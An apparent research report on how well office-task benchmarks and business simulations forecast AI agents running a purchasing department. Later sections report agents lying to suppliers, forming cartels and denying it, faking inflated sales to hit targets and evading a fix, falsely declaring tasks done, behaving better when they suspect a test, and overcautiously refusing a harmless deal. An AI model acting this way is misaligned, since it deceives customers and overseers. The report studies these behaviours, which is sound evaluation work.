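A purchasing department mostly produces paperwork, such as orders, price comparisons and letters to suppliers. Three well-known tests measure how well models do single office tasks like these, and they can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat experienced professionals 71% of the time on one test and completed 2.5% of the projects on another. Anyone forecasting when agents could run a department has to work out which figure is more relevant, if either is.

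### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in an imaginary software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. An agent receives one of 175 tasks in areas such as software, finance, staffing and administration. For some tasks, it has to get missing information from coworkers, who are also language models.

To choose the tasks, the team began with O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and looked for kinds of work that employ many people at high pay. They then wrote the tasks by drawing on their own experience and brainstorming with language models. Most of the 20 people involved had software backgrounds, and *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticizes the tasks' coverage of finance as cursory.

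Each task has several checkpoints, such as contacting the right finance director. A program usually grades them, and a language model grades answers that a program can't judge. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The best model in the first round completed 24% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3%. The paper has no results for models from 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

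Agents did worse at administration and finance than at programming, even though most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers have plenty of public code to train on, while firms keep their administrative and financial records private. The agents also dealt poorly with people. One asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, then declared the task finished without contacting the person named. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

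### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test, covers far more occupations. It includes 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation then compare the professional's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

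Newer models have done the same tasks in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares their work with other models' work rather than with people's. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with a rating of 1,866, while Opus 5, released two months before Opus 5.5, had 1,730. On the usual version of this scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons. The models' work is evidently still improving, but the ratings don't measure how often it is better than a professional's.

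The published expert grading also covers only 220 of the tasks, or five per occupation. A firm that wants to know how well a model does one particular job therefore has very little evidence, even if the average over all 44 occupations is fairly precise.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

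Three trained reviewers decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by mid-2026. Opus 4.8 was at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

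Some of this increase came from better scaffolds. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. As with Anthropic's office shop, nobody has published tests of old models with new scaffolds, or new models with old ones, that would show how much the models themselves contributed.

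| | TheAgentCompany | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of work** | One office task | One document or file set, about 7 hours | One freelance project, about 29 hours |
| **Grader** | A program or a language model | Experts in the occupation | Three trained reviewers |
| **Success means** | Passing every checkpoint | Winning or tying against a professional | Work that a client would accept |
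| **First best score** | 24% | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| **Latest best score** | 30.3% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

### Why one model gets such different scores

Several models have taken more than one of the tests. These are some of their scores:

| Model | TheAgentCompany | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 12.5% (wins only) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | – | 0.8% |
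| GPT-5 | – | 39.0% (wins only) | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71% | 2.5% |

The last column comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. GPT-5.2 had a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on the RLI, but that probably explains at most a small part of the 28-fold difference.

Differences in context can't explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index are so much lower than on GDPval. Both supply the information needed to do the work, though GDPval leaves the model to find some of it on the web. But GDPval scores are probably too high as estimates of performance in an office where requests are vague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

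Project length is another possible explanation, since longer projects give an agent more chances to go wrong. Longer tasks did have lower win rates on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, so it doesn't calculate a METR-style time horizon from them. The type of output seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index projects require video, 3D models and sound, which AI is generally worse at producing. A purchasing department rarely needs that kind of work, so its manager should probably give GDPval more weight.

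The tests also treat flaws differently. Under TheAgentCompany's rules, one missed checkpoint fails the whole task. The partial score for each task is half the percentage of points earned, plus 50 percentage points if the agent completes the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 30.3% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 39.3%, so it must have earned about 48% of the points (2 × 39.3 − 30.3). A GDPval expert can forgive a small mistake if the rest of the document is better than the professional's. Freelance clients are less forgiving of a missing or corrupted file, and reviewers found that 36% of the early agents' projects were incomplete.

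A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When experts looked again at a sample of the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the time, so up to about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. At that rate, a department that sent out 50 such documents a week unchecked could expect nearly one catastrophic failure a week.

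Finally, good formatting may raise a model's score on single office tasks more than it would help the model run a department. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout probably sways GDPval's expert graders, since models scored better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. A result from the test offers some support for this. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work thoroughly, with instructions that were mostly about formatting. Good formatting is part of professional work, but it doesn't correct a wrong quantity on a purchase order.

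Replacing people with an automated judge makes this problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that matched human reviewers on earlier models, then tried it on new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

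### Which parts of purchasing do the tests cover?

Purchasing starts when somebody notices a need and ends when the right goods have arrived and any dispute is over. Judging by the kinds of task they include, the three tests cover it roughly like this:

| Part of the job | What the tests cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing a need** | Working out from a stock file what to reorder, when asked | Checking the stock without being asked |
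| **Finding suppliers** | Searching the web and comparing quotes | Learning over months which suppliers are reliable |
| **Negotiating** | Drafting an offer | Responding to a supplier who refuses it |
| **Approving** | Checking an order against a written budget, or asking a simulated manager | Deciding when to break the budget, and answering for it |
| **Checking delivery** | Comparing an invoice with an order | Counting the boxes and chasing the missing ones |
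| **Handling disputes** | Drafting a complaint | Deciding whether a refund is worth losing the supplier |

The middle column contains work that people can describe in a written request and judge from a file, partly because of how the tests' designers chose their tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that involves a firm's own software or communication between people, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require a team or contact with the client. TheAgentCompany does include colleagues, but their role is to answer the agent's questions rather than negotiate with it. The vending simulations test negotiation better.

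Each of the three tests begins with a request, so none measures whether an agent can decide what to do without being asked. This may be their most important omission. In live trials, agents left without instructions have been idle for most of the available time or left a staffing problem unaddressed until a person raised it. A model could win every GDPval comparison and still have this weakness.

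Tests of single office tasks also mostly leave out handing work over. A buyer who goes on holiday has to tell a colleague which orders are late and which supplier has promised a discount, and the colleague has to use that information. TheAgentCompany offers a little evidence about handovers between agents. A single agent using GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a system of several agents using the same model completed 4.0%. In the system of several agents, the main agent passed web browsing to a specialist that often ran out of steps and, when sent back to continue, often couldn't pick up where it had left off. The two systems also differed in other ways, so poor handovers may not explain the whole gap, and GPT-4o is an old model.

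Single-task tests also start each task afresh. In a real department, last month's choice of supplier affects this month's problems. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that learn from experience, gives this as its reason for using streams of connected tasks, in which later work can depend on earlier decisions.

Being answerable for results is different, because it isn't really an ability. If an order goes wrong, a firm can discipline the buyer who placed it, and the buyer knows this beforehand. The firm can't discipline an agent, so it has to make a person answerable for the agent's orders. That person will want to check them, which takes time however good the agent is.

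### Is a department a bundle of tasks?

One view is that a department is largely a bundle of tasks, so rising task scores are an early sign of what agents will do for whole departments. The best support for this is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well models did over 6,000 tasks drawn from O*NET. Models improved continuously across the range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If models tend to improve at different office tasks together, progress on the tasks that evaluators measure is a reasonable guide to progress on the rest. But the tasks were all text-based and chosen because a language model could plausibly help with them, so the study can't show that coordination is improving at the same rate.

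The opposing view is that coordination and handling exceptions make up most of the job. Someone has to notice that two teams have ordered the same laptops, or that the cheapest supplier has stopped answering its phone. Brand and Burnham lean toward this view. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise, but think even very high scores would lead people to delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking. They compare this with programming, where coding agents have changed the work without doing the whole job.

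The two sides disagree mainly about a quantity that nobody has measured well, which is the share of a department's hours that goes on tasks a person could hand over with a written request. Call this share *s*, and suppose that checking the model's work takes a fraction *r* of the time that doing it would have taken. If the model never makes a mistake, the share of the original hours that people still have to work is

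(1 − s) + s × r

GDPval provides a rough value for *r*. Its tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and a grader's first review of a model's work took 109 minutes, so *r* is about 0.27. Even if a model scored perfectly on GDPval, the number of people a department still needed would depend on how much of its work consisted of such tasks. If they fill 80% of the department's hours, people still have to work 42% of the original hours, and a staff of ten could shrink to about four. If they fill 30%, people still have to work 78% of the original hours, and the department needs about eight of the ten.

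Checking also greatly reduces the gains from models that do make mistakes. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the job whenever the model's work is worse than a professional's, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The first number is the model's time, the second is the review time, and 0.61 is the share of tasks where GPT-5 didn't win. The process is only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do the work from the start. With GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60% and the same times, it would be about 1.5 times as fast. With a model that always won, it would be about 3.6 times as fast.

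These figures probably understate the benefit, because managers review people's work too, and Patwardhan and colleagues didn't count that time. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and fixing a nearly finished document is quicker than starting again. But the calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the benefit. Once models are good, further gains depend heavily on how much checking a firm thinks it needs, which task scores don't measure.

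The disagreement is also about whether agents can learn how a particular firm does things, which *GDPevo* (2026) tests. It breaks business workflows into separate rules, spreads the rules over five training tasks, and combines them in new ways in five test tasks. An agent that has learned the rules should do better on the test tasks. Experience with the training tasks raised agents' accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but the best agent remained far below the 91.6% possible with full information.

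This result supports the coordination view, because a new buyer learns most of a firm's habits by working there, and the agents did this poorly. But it also supports the other side, because it suggests that the agents mainly lacked knowledge rather than skill, so a firm that wrote its rules down might get much better results from the same model. How much that would help depends on how many of the rules people could write down. It's easy to put "Orders over $5,000 need two quotes" in a manual, but nobody may think to add "be patient with this supplier, because they helped us out during the strike" until it matters.

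Current models still fail many longer professional tasks, even when someone else sets the task. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports that the best model on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of 122 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra just behind. So coordination isn't the only obstacle, and for now better task scores should bring real gains whichever view is right. The views predict different results when those scores approach 100%.

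### What would settle the disagreement?

The most useful evidence would come from putting an agent to work in a real department and recording every time a person steps in. None of the three tests does this, and for the live shops there are anecdotes about human help but no full record. GDPval's calculation of review time is the nearest substitute, but it combines separate measurements of doing the work and checking it, and no firm worked that way.

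A purchasing department could run such a trial for six months. For each order, it would record who noticed the need, how many minutes people spent on it, and why they got involved, such as to correct a mistake in the paperwork, supply a missing fact, deal with an exception, or give an approval that the firm's rules require. The department would then repeat the trial with a newer model that scores higher on office tasks.

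Suppose people spend 30 minutes on each order with the old model, and the new model makes half as many paperwork mistakes. If they spent 20 of those minutes correcting paperwork, the total falls to 20 minutes, a saving of a third. If they spent only five minutes on corrections, the total falls to 27.5 minutes, a saving of 8%. A large saving would favour the bundle view over the view that most of the job is coordination and exceptions.

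The department should also check a random sample of orders in which nobody intervened, because a low number of interventions could mean that the agent did well or that nobody noticed its mistakes. It would need the same records for its human buyers, because managers also answer their questions, approve their orders and sort out their disputes. An agent that needs 20 minutes of help per order may not be much more trouble than a new employee.

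## Do agents behave the same outside the test?

An agent that did well in a simulation may act differently when a firm gives it a budget to buy from real suppliers. It may have made its money from features of the simulation that real markets lack. It may also have acted as it did because it suspected it was being tested.

### Suppliers who believe what they are told

The language model that plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench has no costs to cover, so an agent may negotiate a price that no real wholesaler would accept. Chen and colleagues criticise the vending simulations because a simulated supplier can reward unrealistic promises.

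In one run described by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get a discount. It falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which cut the cost by 26%. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Claude World, a site for users of Anthropic's coding tool, reports that the older Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut with a false claim of exclusivity.

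Human buyers bluff too, and some suppliers give in. But a real wholesaler knows its own costs and can ask to see an invoice. The problem is serious because the ranking of the best models probably depends on purchasing.

In CEO-Bench, fixed rules determine almost every outcome. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum the customer accepts at that price, whatever the agent says about it. Negotiations with large clients work the same way. This stops agents from talking their way to a profit, but it leaves out honest persuasion, which is part of sales. As a compromise, a language model could write a supplier's emails while a program sets the lowest price the supplier can accept.

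### Tuning to a known test

Developers can also fit a model or its scaffold to a benchmark they know. Even without deliberate tuning, a model may have read about the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper what goes into the demand formula. An agent that knows this can work out the best price from a few experiments, a shortcut that real shopkeepers don't have. Fable 5.2 came 12th, so it gained little from this, but a bolder model might use the knowledge better.

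General business training is harder to judge. Petersson said in his 2026 talk that Anthropic had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to develop business skills, which seemed to him to explain why it scored worse than Opus 4.7. If he is right, such training raised the scores of earlier Claude models, but it may have taught them either skills that would help in any purchasing department or habits that only work in simulations.

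Fresh and hidden versions of a test help to separate the two. Andon Labs has retired the first Vending-Bench, and it also keeps some business simulations unpublished. An evaluator could run an old model and a new one on a public version and on a hidden version with different products, suppliers and demand formulas. The part of the improvement that doesn't carry over is

(new − old, public version) − (new − old, hidden version)

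If the new model earns $4,000 more than the old one on the public version and $1,500 more on the hidden one, $2,500 of the gain is specific to the public test. This comparison is only valid if similar skill earns similar profits on both versions. Outsiders also can't check hidden tests for mistakes.

CEO-Bench links the parts of its market to make tuning harder. A quality problem with one group of clients damages the company's reputation with related groups, so a developer can't easily improve one decision at a time. But the rules are public and don't change, so a determined developer could still learn them.

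### Misconduct in pursuit of profit

Agents in Vending-Bench are told to make money, and in the competitive version several have lied and fixed prices without being told to. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

In July 2026, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring vending machines. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the "management" to punish it. Every report sent to the management address received an acknowledgement, but none led to an intervention.

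Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. That count is a poor measure of harm, because customers benefit when a seller undercuts a cartel. It is easier to condemn Opus 5 for lying to suppliers about competing offers and ignoring complaints that deserved a refund.

High scores don't depend on such conduct. These are Andon Labs' findings for five recent models, with their balances from the ordinary version of the test:

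| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

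Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This avoids treating poor memory as dishonesty.

Conduct doesn't improve steadily with each release either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's unpublished simulations, while the slightly older Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

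### Fake sales between coffee roasters

*CoffeeBench* provides the most controlled evidence of how misconduct starts. In its main runs, where agents tried to maximise their income, the evaluated roaster never traded with or messaged its rival. The researchers then told both roasters that the board would replace them if they missed a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target.

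GPT-6 Astra ran one coffee roasting firm and proposed a swap to the other on the first day. When another copy of Astra ran the rival firm, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 in revenue. Neither had to pay for 90 days, and the run would be over by then.

A second experiment replaced the revenue target with an income target of $8,000. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. Each recorded the sale as a profit of almost $12,000 and the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One roaster then turned away real orders because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first.

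The researchers tried to close this loophole by revaluing leftover stock at market prices at the end of the run. The number of runs with inflated swaps was:

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
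| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Revaluation mostly worked, but the two copies of Astra found a way around it. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to shops and instead sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

Astra had never lied in Vending-Bench but took part in fake sales in another simulation, so a clean record in one simulation is weak evidence about conduct in another. The result also depended on Astra's partner. Sonnet 5.5 refused every swap because the revenue would have had "no real economic substance", so a trial that paired Astra only with Sonnet would have had no fake sales.

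The prompt was unusually harsh, since it threatened replacement and declared profit irrelevant, so the results don't show how often agents would commit fraud in an ordinary firm. But real managers also work to targets, some of them badly designed. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) also found that financial pressure can push agents running failing businesses toward harmful ways of making money.

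### Should misconduct lower the score?

A firm would be liable for a cartel that its agent joined, so the agent's profit overstates what the firm would keep. The score could subtract the expected penalty. If a cartel adds $2,000 to the year's profit and has a 10% chance of leading to a $30,000 fine, the expected fine is $3,000 and the cartel lowers the score by $1,000. If the chance is 5%, the cartel raises the score by $500. The score would then depend on a guess about law enforcement, and it would treat breaking the law as an ordinary business expense.

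Running each model with and without an explicit ban on fraud would be more useful. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated swaps. The agents then tried to reach the target lawfully, such as by selling below cost. A forecaster should use the profit earned under the ban. The difference between the two profits would measure how much of the original score came from misconduct.

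Agents may break a ban under some kinds of pressure. In a run reported by Andon Labs, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Even with a ban, evaluators would have to read the logs and report any violations separately from the profit.

### Losing money by being too agreeable or too cautious

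The first agents to run real vending machines had the opposite problem. They put customers' happiness before profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Gemini did the same at the Stockholm café, where it agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was much harder to manipulate but sometimes refused too much. Petersson describes how it turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, though a few extra customers would have covered the cost of a coffee.

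Better behaviour explains at most part of Opus 4.8's low score. Honesty may have weakened it in negotiations, since the less honest Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Andon Labs also found mistakes that an honest agent could have avoided. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine nearly empty.

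### Does the agent know it is in a simulation?

Agents in business simulations often recognise that they are in one, and some mention it when deciding what to do. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 considered which actions the simulation might punish. In one case, it noticed a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules, and raised its prices by about 34%. Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, because Andon Labs had built both into the test.

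These remarks don't prove that the agents would have acted differently with real customers. The best evidence that suspicion changes behaviour comes from outside business. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

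An agent that suspects it is in a test may therefore treat customers worse, if it thinks they aren't real, or behave better than usual, if it thinks someone is grading it. Suspicion can also affect profit, as it did when Fable 5.2 placed small, cautious orders.

Differences in how often models suspect a test could create a false trend in measured misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of its runs, evaluators will measure a rate of about 21%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to about 10%. Misconduct would appear to have halved, although the new model would behave no better in a real shop.

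Newer models seem more likely to suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

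Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results about its conduct. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had rated Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models days before Andon Labs published its account of broken agreements and invented offers. Opus 5 may have recognised Anthropic's audit as a test of honesty, or competition for customers may have brought out conduct that the audit didn't test for.

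Petersson told PYMNTS that models behave very differently in real life (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). The public record supports this only loosely, because the generous agents in real shops were mostly older models than the ruthless ones in simulations. Either the model or the setting could explain the difference.

Bad conduct in a simulation matters even if the agent knew its customers weren't real, because an agent that sometimes mistakes real customers for simulated ones could cheat them too. After several security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet.

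### Copying a real business

As a remedy, Andon Labs proposes copying one of its real businesses, including the agent's past messages, and simulating what happens next, so evaluators can repeat the same decision many times with different models.

Petersson says this greatly reduces suspicion, and that a model can't possibly tell in the first few turns that it has left the real world. During his talk, he copied the company's San Francisco shop and asked the agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. It replied that it was running "a very real store". One confident answer is weak evidence, but it is closer to the result the method is meant to produce than Fable 5.2's suspicion of its suppliers.

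Andon Labs used the method to study an incident at one of its radio stations, where Gemini agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Even with no failures in 25 attempts, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could have a true failure rate as high as 11%. All the attempts also started from the same moment at the same station.

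Copying would also allow a fairer comparison of the two models that have run the Stockholm café, because Andon Labs could start both from the same day with the same stock, debts and staff. Even then, one of them would start with the results of decisions it would never have made, so the test would partly measure how well it handles problems left by another manager.

A business's records can't show how customers would react to choices it never made. GPT-5.5 ran into this problem when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It looked at the sales records, found that nobody had bought anything outside the existing hours, and judged those hours to be ideal. But nobody could have bought anything at other times, because the café had always been closed then. A simulation built from the same records would have no data on evening customers, so it would have to make them up.

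Prices raise the same difficulty. Suppose the café has always charged the same amount for a coffee, and a simulated agent raises the price by 20%. If customers aren't very sensitive to price (an elasticity of −0.5), the café sells 10% fewer coffees and revenue rises by 8%. If they are sensitive (an elasticity of −2), it sells 40% fewer and revenue falls by 28%. The café's records are consistent with both assumptions, so whether the agent's choice looks good depends on which elasticity the simulation's builder chose.

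The error also grows with time. An agent that answers a refund request in the first few messages is relying almost entirely on real history. After six simulated months, it is dealing mostly with invented customers and suppliers, and it has had more chances to notice the simulation. Copies are therefore much better for testing single decisions than for estimating a year's profit.

Andon Labs could check how quickly a simulated copy of the café diverges from the real one by starting the copy from the café's records on 1 June, letting the same model run it for a month, and comparing the result with what happened in June. It would need several simulated runs, because the agent wouldn't make exactly the same choices each time. To learn the effects of prices and opening hours the café hasn't tried, Andon Labs would have to test some of them in the real café first, for example by staying open late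 on randomly chosen evenings.

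## How are trial results turned into forecasts, and how have those forecasts done?

Trials measure existing models, so forecasters need a way to predict how future models will perform. They usually extend the trend in past scores, predict scores on a hard test from a general measure of ability, or ask people who are good at forecasting. These methods can give dates years apart for the same capability.

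### Extending a line through past scores

The simplest method is to plot each record score against the release date of the model that set it, then extend the line. On 18 November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro set the record on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business, with $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to $8,018 on 5 February 2026, 79 days later. A forecaster that February could have extended the line through these scores to estimate when a model would reach $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could make.

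If the record grows by the same number of dollars every day, the daily gain is

(8,018 − 5,478) / 79 ≈ $32.15

At that rate, the remaining $54,982 would take 1,710 days, so a model would reach $63,000 in October 2030.

If the record grows by the same percentage every day, it doubles about every 144 days. The time needed is then

79 × ln(63,000 / 8,018) / ln(8,018 / 5,478) ≈ 428 days

which gives April 2027, three and a half years earlier. We can check both lines against later records:

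| Date | Actual record | Same dollars | Same percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2026 | $10,937 (Claude Opus 4.7) | $10,240 | $11,180 |
| 2 September 2026 | $11,182 (Claude Opus 5) | $14,740 | $21,970 |
| 3 September 2026 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | $14,770 | $22,070 |
| 10 November 2026 | $16,484 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | $16,960 | $30,640 |

By November, the dollar line was within 3% of the score that 新智元 reports for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the percentage line was almost double that score. The dollar line's accuracy was partly luck, because records come in jumps and the error depends on the day we check. On 2 September the dollar line was almost a third too high, and a day later, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it was 5% too low. In April, the percentage line was the closer of the two.

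Two points can't show which kind of growth is happening, because both lines pass exactly through them. They also leave no errors from which to estimate how far off the forecast might be. Andon Labs gives Opus 4.6's score a margin of $1,367 either way. If we move that one score by its margin and leave Gemini 3 Pro's alone, the date for $63,000 changes enormously:

| Score for Opus 4.6 | Same dollars | Same percentage |
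|---|---|---|
| $6,651 | Mid-2036 | August 2028 |
| $8,018 | October 2030 | April 2027 |
| $9,385 | January 2029 | November 2026 |

The earliest of these dates has already passed, with the record at about a quarter of $63,000.

Later scores narrow the range a little. Redrawn from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the dollar line reaches $63,000 in December 2030 and the percentage line reaches it in January 2028. The percentage line's date has moved nine months later over nine months, which is a good reason to distrust it. Andon Labs' straight line, fitted to the records up to September, rises more slowly, at $822 a month. At that pace, getting from Carbon's score to $63,000 would take until mid-2031.

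Forecasting from a comparison of two trends is riskier still. Andon Labs projects that the best Chinese models will catch up with the best Western ones in October 2027, because the Chinese record has risen by $1,047 a month, $225 more than the Western record. The Chinese models are 111 days, or about $3,000, behind, and at these rates they would close the gap in about 13 months. If their record rose by $950 a month instead, closing the gap would take nearly two years.

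Neither line allows for a ceiling, but a vending machine's limited slots and customers restrict what it can earn. On the percentage line, the record would reach $126,000 less than five months after reaching $63,000, which is probably impossible in this simulation. An S-shaped curve that passes through the first two records and levels off at $63,000 predicts about $24,900 for November 2026. However, the $63,000 ceiling is only an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so using it adds another guess to the forecast.

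Changing the scaffold would also break either line. If Andon Labs added a program that tracked stock and compared suppliers, the record might jump without any new model, and a forecaster could mistake the jump for faster progress.

### Predicting a hard test from general ability

A difficult test of agents may have results for only a few models, but general measures of ability cover nearly all of them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use this to make a forecast in two steps. Their general measure is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They predict the rating from the release date, then the test score from the rating:

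rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

They fit the first equation only to models that had the highest rating yet at release, because the aim is to predict the best model at a given time. They fit the second to every model with a score. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, so the same gain in rating raises the score a lot in the middle of the scale and little near the top. A gain that takes one model from 50% to 73% would take another from 90% to only 96%.

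To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models with known results on six tests, none of which involved an agent acting through tools. They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted the equations to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. They compared six versions of the method, and the typical errors, in percentage points, were:

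| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of results on many tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

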